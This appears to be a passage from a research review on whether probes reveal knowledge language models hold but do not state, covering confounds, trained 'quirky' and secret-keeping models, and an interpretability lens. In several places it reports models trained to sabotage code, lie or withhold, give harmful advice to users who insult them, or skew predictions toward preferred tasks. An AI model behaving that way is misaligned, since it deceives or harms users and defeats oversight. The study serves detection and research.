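The probe's labelled examples also give it an advantage over the model's own answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but were 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. A good prompt can also be hard to beat. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that asking models to classify their own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for their best lie-detection method.

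Calibration can't explain a probe's advantage on AUROC or on K, the measure used by Gekhman and colleagues, because both depend only on the order of the answers. A probe that does better on these measures has information about the ranking that the token probabilities lack.

### Detecting recall instead of truth

A model can give a wrong answer because it has learned nothing about the subject, or because it has learned a strong but misleading association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer Chicago because the two names often appear together. It has recalled a real association, so its hidden states may resemble those behind a correct answer. When a model invents a birthplace for an obscure person,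 it has little to recall, so its hidden states may look different.

To separate these cases, the researchers blocked later tokens from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of 12,293 responses from Llama 3 (8B), 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

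They then trained probes to separate correct answers from one type of error at a time. The best probe read the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Llama 3, associated | Llama 3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
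| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes detected unassociated errors well, but for Llama 3 the subject's page views alone detected them nearly as well. Associated errors were much harder to detect, and they were more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama 3's responses about the most popular third of subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular third.

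This test is particularly hard because the researchers selected associated errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, which made some resemblance in the hidden states inevitable. They acknowledge this for the flow of information from the subject, but other interventions also showed that the model processes the two similarly. The results also partly support probes, since the best probe's AUROC on associated errors was still well above 0.5, while token probabilities did no better than chance. Each question had only one answer, so the study doesn't show how well a probe would rank several answers to the same question.

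*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* partly answers Cheang and colleagues by suggesting that probes use more than one kind of evidence. In 12 models, the researchers blocked information from the key words of the question. The probe's prediction changed for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and stayed the same for others, which they call answer-anchored. For the answer-anchored group, the prediction changed little even when they removed the question, so the probe must have been using information in the answer itself.

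Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned more popular subjects. The researchers conclude that the question matters most when the model has the relevant knowledge. But the definition of "question-anchored" may produce part of this pattern. If blocking the question generally makes the probe classify answers as wrong, only answers it first classified as right can switch and so count as question-anchored, and these will more often be correct.

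Treating the two kinds of evidence differently improved detection. On Natural Questions, the AUROC for Llama 3 (8B) rose from 0.702 to 0.791 when the researchers strengthened or weakened the flow from the question according to the predicted pathway. But they didn't test Cheang and colleagues' associated errors separately, and evidence in the answer may reflect how plausible the answer sounds rather than whether it's true.

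### Detecting the model's own judgement

When asked to judge its own answers, a model usually labels the right ones correct and the wrong ones incorrect. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may therefore learn to detect the model's judgement rather than correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by looking at cases where they disagree.

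In Lu's example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197. The correct product is 196, but when asked whether it believes its answer is correct, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. Correctness and self-judgement have four combinations:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

The answer 197 belongs to group C. A probe that detects correctness should score group B above group C, while one that detects self-judgement should score C above B. Comparing groups A and D can't show which of the two a probe detects, because either kind of probe should score A higher.

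Lu used chat versions of Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and OLMo 3 (7B). Each model gave eight answers to each question, with some questions about mathematics and others about film actors. Lu kept questions that had both right and wrong answers, picked one of each, and kept the pair only if the model was at least 70% confident in its judgement of each answer. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

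Let A, B, C and D also stand for the average hidden states of the four groups. Lu computes a self-judgement direction S and a correctness direction O:

S = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

O = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)].

A probe based only on cases in which correctness and judgement agree mixes the two, because the difference A − D equals S + O. On the data used to compute it, the probe scores group C above group B by an average of |S|² − |O|². This means the probe follows the model's judgement whenever S, the difference associated with judgement, is larger than O, the difference associated with correctness.

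Lu also computed a direction from the average difference between all right and all wrong answers, without using the judgements. Lu computed it on one subject and tested it on the conflict cases (groups B and C) from the other. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank the wrong answers the model endorsed above the right answers the model rejected (AUROC 0.567 to 0.874 for that order).

The next table shows how well S and O transferred between subjects. The first AUROC measures how well S ranks endorsed answers above rejected ones, and the second measures how well O ranks right answers above wrong ones.

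| Model | Source and test subjects | S for self-judgement | O for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Mathematics to films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Films to mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mathematics to films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Films to mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | Mathematics to films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | Films to mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
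| OLMo 3 (7B) | Mathematics to films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | Films to mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction worked in every case, while the correctness direction tended to give the wrong order. The same happened in all 16 tests on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Differences in answer length or probability didn't explain the results on mathematics and films. Even within one subject, O ranked conflict cases above chance only for Llama 3.1 on mathematics. Lu concludes that a probe's success on a new subject is not enough to show that it detects correctness.

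The hidden states may still contain information about correctness even when the ranking is reversed. On the data used to compute it, O scores group B above group C by an average of |O|² − O · S. This difference is negative if S is much larger than O and points in a similar direction. Lu used simple averages and didn't test nonlinear probes or probes adapted to each task. A classifier trained on all four groups in equal numbers might separate correctness from self-judgement better.

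The cases are also unusual, because Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Lu doesn't estimate how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, and tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters.

Defenders of probes can also cite Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked answers better than P(True), a measure of the model's own judgement of an answer. A probe that detected only that judgement should not have done better, unless it measured the judgement more precisely than P(True) did.

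### Detecting how hard the question is

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may have learned only which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's hidden states. If those states work as well as the first model's own, the prediction doesn't depend on information found only in the first model.

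The experiments used Qwen2.5 (7B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Gemma 2 (9B) on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. The probes read hidden states at the last token of the question, before any answer. On the full test sets, a model's own states had no clear advantage on mathematics, and only Gemma's had a clear advantage on factual questions.

The models agreed so often that this test could have missed private information. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually a sign that Llama will too. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong.

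On these questions, a model's own states predicted its success better than other models' states did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small. When the comparison also included probes on a larger model, Qwen3 (32B), the advantage averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers and was no longer statistically significant in two of the nine cases. It was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit model-specific recall of facts. There was still no advantage on mathematics problems.

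Testing only on disagreements may exaggerate the advantage. If another model's states indicate that it will succeed, the probe will usually predict success for the first model too, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. The mathematics results suggest that this handicap can't explain the whole advantage, since the same selection produced no advantage there. However, some of the mathematics sets were small, with as few as 142 questions.

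When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their ability to predict success. Much of what the probes detected was therefore not private to the model, and familiarity with the topic seems to matter. Having the probe compare answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, can avoid this problem.

### A checklist for a claimed gap

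The table applies these tests to Gekhman and colleagues' claim that their models had hidden knowledge. The claim holds up well against explanations based on calibration and question difficulty, but less well against misleading associations and changes of prompt.

| Other explanation | Test | Evidence from Gekhman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorised labels | Train it on random labels, and test the real probe on new facts | They tested new questions and checked for facts shared with the training set |
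| It found another feature | Change the wording, add an irrelevant cue or give the model a persona | They used one wording per question |
| It is only better calibrated | Compare rankings, and give the model's answers equal help from labels or examples | K depends only on ranking, but the P(True) prompt had no examples |
| It detects recall | Score errors based on strong associations separately | K combines all wrong answers |
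| It detects self-judgement | Test right answers the model rejects and wrong ones it endorses | The probe beat P(True), but K doesn't separate these cases |
| It detects easy questions | Compare answers to the same question, and try another model's hidden states | K compares answers to the same question |

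## Deciding what a gap shows about the predictor

A probe can pass every test on this checklist without showing why the assistant gave a wrong answer when the network contained the right one. The cause matters because it affects what a user should do. If the assistant exaggerates its confidence, the user only needs to correct for that, but a model that withholds answers is unreliable even on subjects it has learned well. The table gives six explanations, an observation that would favour each one, and whether the same gap should appear in the base model.

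| Explanation | Observation that would favour it | Same gap in the base model? |
|---|---|---|
| The persona limits what the model says | The chat model gives the right answer when it continues a document or plays a better-informed character | No, unless the prompt suggests a similar character |
| Reward training distorts confidence | Calibration worsens during post-training, but the ranking of answers stays the same | No |
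| Recall depends on context | The model completes a text with the fact but fails a question about it | Yes |
| The internal signal never reaches the output | A probe beats the token probabilities under every prompt, and changing the signal's path inside the network changes the answers | Yes |
| The model withholds the answer | The right answer disappears only for certain users, or only when giving it has a cost | No, unless the text calls for a secretive character |
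| The probe supplies the knowledge | The model does as well as the probe once it has the same labelled examples | Yes |

Several explanations can hold for one model, and it can be hard to tell whether a persona lacks knowledge or is withholding it. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train the assistant to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying because Bob doesn't know. A probe could find the same gap in both cases. However, Marks and colleagues expect a network to represent an assistant's deception much as it represents deception by people in its training text, so signs of deception in the hidden states would suggest that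 the network is simulating the lying Alice.

### Looking for the gap in the base model

The first test is to take the same two readings from the base model on the same questions, with worked examples in the prompt. If the gap is about as large there, neither post-training nor the assistant persona can be its main cause. Poorly calibrated stated confidence is one such gap, because base models have it too. If the gap appears only in the chat model, post-training caused it, but the researcher still has to find out whether it did so through the persona.

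Reading the chat model's probabilities outside the assistant's replies doesn't fully remove the persona's influence. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message offering one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability exercise, which the model tends to choose when it can, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off at "it came up", and the model continued the user's words with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and the sides swapped, it gave substantially more probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task. The base model typically stayed near 50%, the correct probability for a fair coin.

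Post-training had changed the network's predictions about an event outside the assistant's control, and the base model's predictions were more accurate. Reading a chat model's probabilities outside the assistant's replies therefore cannot replace testing the base model.

### False examples and earlier layers

Base models can also give wrong answers that their hidden states don't fully support. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied eight base models and instruction-tuned versions of three of them on 14 text classification datasets. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, for example with every positive text labelled "negative" and every negative text labelled "positive".

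With 40 examples, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were false. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the swapped label about twice as often as it did without examples, so it had learned to copy the false pattern.

The researchers applied the network's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to see what it would have predicted partway through its computation. This method, called the logit lens, requires no training, so it can't add knowledge as a probe might. Accuracy was similar for both prompts in the early layers. In GPT-J, it diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy then rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. The table gives average accuracy for the full network and for a network without its late layers.

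| Model | False labels, full network | False labels, late layers removed | Correct labels, full network | Correct labels, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Removing GPT-J's late layers recovered 10 of the 28 points it had lost, or about 37%. For GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the gain was less than one point, within the margin of error. The pattern also appeared in the instruction-tuned models, and Llama 2 (7B) was more accurate after 19 layers than after all of them on every dataset.

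Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads in the late layers that attend to the labels of earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy difference between the two prompts by an average of 38.9% and hardly affected accuracy when the labels were correct.

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model has computed the right answer but gives the wrong one because it is imitating the examples in its prompt. Forty examples with swapped labels are strong evidence that the next label will be swapped too, so a good predictor should favour the wrong label, and doing so doesn't mean that the full network is malfunctioning. The gap appears without an assistant persona or reward training because predicting the document now calls for a different label from classifying the text correctly.

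### Training a character to be wrong

A model might misclassify a text in these tests because it was never able to classify that text correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made this explanation less likely by training each model to give both right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

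The training labels are correct when the prompt contains the name Alice, but follow a rule that produces systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for example, the largest city in a region is labeled as its capital, and an addition is labeled correct only if the first digit of the result is one too high.

In the main test, the researchers trained a linear probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and applied it to the hardest quarter in Bob's. This resembles a situation in which people can check only a model's easy answers and the model is unreliable on the hard ones. They measured success as

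share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of one trained on the false labels in Bob's. Averaged over the datasets, these were 0.87 and 0.53. The best method, a logistic regression that reads the hidden states for both possible answers, scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%. These percentages are shares of a difference in AUROC, which measures ranking, so they are not the share of Bob's errors that the probe corrected.

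The averages also combine very different results across datasets. The best method recovered 81% of the gap on addition but only 40% on science questions. On capitals, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover.

Because Alice's answers are correct, a probe trained on her prompts could learn to detect either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, and nobody would have such labels when the model's real errors are unknown.

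Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. It was therefore much less effective when used as intended, on questions that people can't label.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unreliable answers. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores across the layers for Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new pattern was from it. The best versions of this detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector can flag questions that the network is processing unusually, but it doesn't supply the right answers.

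### Why an installed falsehood may differ from an ordinary error

A quirky model has to work out the truth in Alice's prompts because it is trained to answer them correctly. Some of Bob's errors also depend on the truth. For example, if Bob accepts only sums whose first digit is one too high, the network has to work out something about the correct sum to give his answer, so a probe on his prompts may find the truth as an intermediate step. By contrast, a model that gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure singer doesn't need the right birthplace at any step, and may never have learned it.

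The method of training may also help the probe. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged. When they also trained some of the models by changing all the parameters, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models trained with LoRA. The difference is small, but errors that develop throughout pretraining could be more deeply mixed with the network's other computations than errors introduced by either method.

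Bob's errors follow one rule per dataset, and the model applies it when his name appears in the prompt. Ordinary errors have many causes, including gaps in the training text and misleading associations, and no word in the prompt marks them. Results from quirky models are therefore good evidence that probes can find knowledge a model has and doesn't state, but they don't show what share of ordinary errors involve such knowledge. Installed falsehoods also vary in how easy they are to detect. Cooney's lie detectors did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models that lied because of a prompt.

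Later work has studied models that keep secrets instead of making false statements. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a "Taboo" model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to learn it from descriptions. The researchers could recover the word from the network's internal states, and also from its outputs alone. A model can therefore withhold something from ordinary users without having hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, because a good enough question may reveal the secret.

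*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the same model to reveal what the first one leaves out. This persona is meant to use the network's internal information directly, which an external probe can't do. Even if this works, researchers would still need to do the usual check that training the second persona hadn't taught the model the answers.

### What a model can put into words

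Information in the hidden states might also be missing from an answer because the model can't readily report it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this in Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the hidden states for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce the token now or later. "J-space" is the paper's name for the hidden states that a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can combine to form.

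In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens gave "Soccer" a high score. When they replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then divided the network's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. When they swapped this part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder at the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials, and even this effect disappeared when they prevented the J-space from changing in response. So most of a concept's representation had little direct effect on what the model reported.

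A network can also use information correctly while giving a wrong answer about it. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in French. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers created this gap between Claude's answers to direct questions and its text completion by changing only a small part of the network's state.

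According to Anthropic, the J-space already exists in the base model, so the assistant persona can't be what separates reportable information from the rest. Post-training does change what the J-space contains. In one example, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger. "WARNING" appears in the chat model's J-space while the model processes the message, but it appears in the base model's J-space only when that model starts generating the reply.

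The lens may also help identify withholding. Anthropic examined a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. At the start of the model's replies to ordinary programming requests, its J-space contained words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which did not appear in the J-space of an unmodified model.

These reporting experiments used concepts such as soccer and didn't test whether an answer is correct. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Claude could still recall simple facts after the researchers removed the contents of the J-space, so failures to recall a fact may have another cause. A direct test would divide a correctness probe's direction in the same way. If most of the probe's accuracy came from the part outside the J-space, this would support the explanation that the signal exists but doesn't reach the output.

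### What different accounts of the predictor expect

What researchers expect of these gaps depends on what they think a predictor is. The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares the trained network to a simulator and distinguishes it from the characters it plays. A network that can write convincing lines for both an expert and a beginner must have the expert's knowledge even when it writes the beginner's. On this view, gaps are normal in base models as well as chat models, and changing the character should change the answer. Quirky models fit this description, although researchers trained their two characters deliberately.

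Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human ability is not an upper limit for predictors, using the example of factoring products of primes. If he is right, a gap could include knowledge that no person has. But his argument describes what would reduce the training penalty, and training may not achieve it. A network that can't factor a large number will spread its probability over many possible factors and incur a higher penalty.

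Others object that a model predicts a distribution and doesn't simulate any single character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates the model's final answer several times from the same point, the model can name different objects that all fit its earlier replies. The soccer experiment doesn't contradict this, because the researchers read the choice immediately before the model named it.

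On this view, part of the gap between an answer and the token probabilities is unavoidable, since a single reply can't display a distribution. The probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about what the writer believes. Suppose the style of a document suggests a 70% chance that its writer knows Australia's capital and a 30% chance that the writer believes it is Sydney. A good predictor will give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, even if the network has clear information that Canberra is the capital. A probe that scored "Canberra" at 0.99 would be better evidence about Australia's capital than the token probability, even though the token probability is a good prediction of the text.

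Under Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of the characters the network has learned to simulate. They compare the network to an author and the assistant to a character, and an error can come from either. The network could also write a false line for some purpose other than portraying the character. That would count against their model, but they think most of the strange errors assistants make are not of this kind.

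Since developers train the assistant to be accurate, the persona selection model suggests that most simple factual errors reflect limits of the network. Frontier models complicate this expectation by failing to recall many facts they have encoded. Marks and colleagues could reasonably reply that a network may simulate a knowledgeable assistant imperfectly and so fail to use a fact it has stored. That reply would make their account harder to test with factual questions alone.

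Marks and colleagues give an example of a gap within a single response. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that the equation was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network made conflicting predictions about the assistant, both as a character who answers "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and as one who is knowledgeable and helpful.

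Newer experiments suggest that the assistant may not be a single, stable character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people, 100 of which featured a helper who gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it and in none with users who stayed polite. It discussed the same topics with both groups, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the harmful advice. The researchers think the results may conflict with the persona selection model, since the assistant took on traits from stories that contained only human characters.

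Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, describe the usual assistant as a patchwork of traits from many speakers. Such an assistant could show different gaps on different topics and should behave less consistently than a single well-defined character. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with a consistent assistant persona in about 10% of the pretraining documents, and compared them with models that received the persona later or not at all. Their tests focused on values and resistance to misuse. They release the models and checkpoints, so other researchers could test whether the way a persona develops affects how much knowledge it leaves unused.

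### From a gap to hidden capability

A gap that passes the checks supports the conclusion that the predictor has at least the knowledge shown by the better score. It may have more, because another probe or prompt might find answers that the one used missed. But we can't use the size of a gap on tested facts to estimate the network's knowledge of anything else.

In the main studies, people chose the facts and labelled the answers. Gekhman and colleagues asked about spouses and authors, and Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia. When a model fails to name a book's author, a user could look the name up. Finding that name in the model's hidden states is evidence of unused knowledge, but not of superhuman cognition.

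Ranking answers also requires less than producing them. A probe may rank a correct proof above a flawed one even if the network could not have written either. Likewise, it is easier to rank an experiment's real result above an invented one than to come up with the real result. Anyone claiming that a network has a hidden capability should therefore specify whether it can produce the answer or only recognise it.

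The evidence that predictors exceed people comes from separate experiments. Shlegeris and colleagues, whose participants were worse than GPT-3 at guessing the next token, also compared people and models on perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average prediction penalty in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

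People can't give a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed 54 participants two at a time. One was the real next token and the other came from a small GPT-2 model. The participants rated how likely each was to be the real one by choosing one of 11 percentages. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated that people had a higher perplexity than even the smallest standard GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters.

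This estimate is rough, and it partly measures how well people express probabilities. Someone with good judgement about language would still score poorly if they chose 99% too often. Some participants also found the scoring system hard to understand, and the test covered only 120 passages. The simpler guessing game avoids these problems, and practice made little difference to the results. Seven people each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and were still right only 26% to 32% of the time.

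The models may predict text better than people partly because they have broader knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that models can store more general knowledge than people, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. Shlegeris and colleagues add that a predictor has to consider every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only a good one. This is why people could write more coherent text than GPT-2 while predicting text less well.

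None of these models was answering as an assistant, so the experiments can't show that a persona conceals superhuman ability, even when combined with the studies of hidden knowledge. A convincing test would use questions whose answers nobody knew when the researchers recorded the model's predictions. Once the answers were known, the internal score would have to beat both human experts and the assistant's own answers.

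Training a probe for such a test would be difficult because the probe needs labelled answers. Researchers would have to train it on questions people can answer and hope it still worked on questions people can't. The 75% that Mallen and colleagues recovered on harder questions is encouraging, but those questions also had known answers, and the errors came from a character the researchers had trained to make them.
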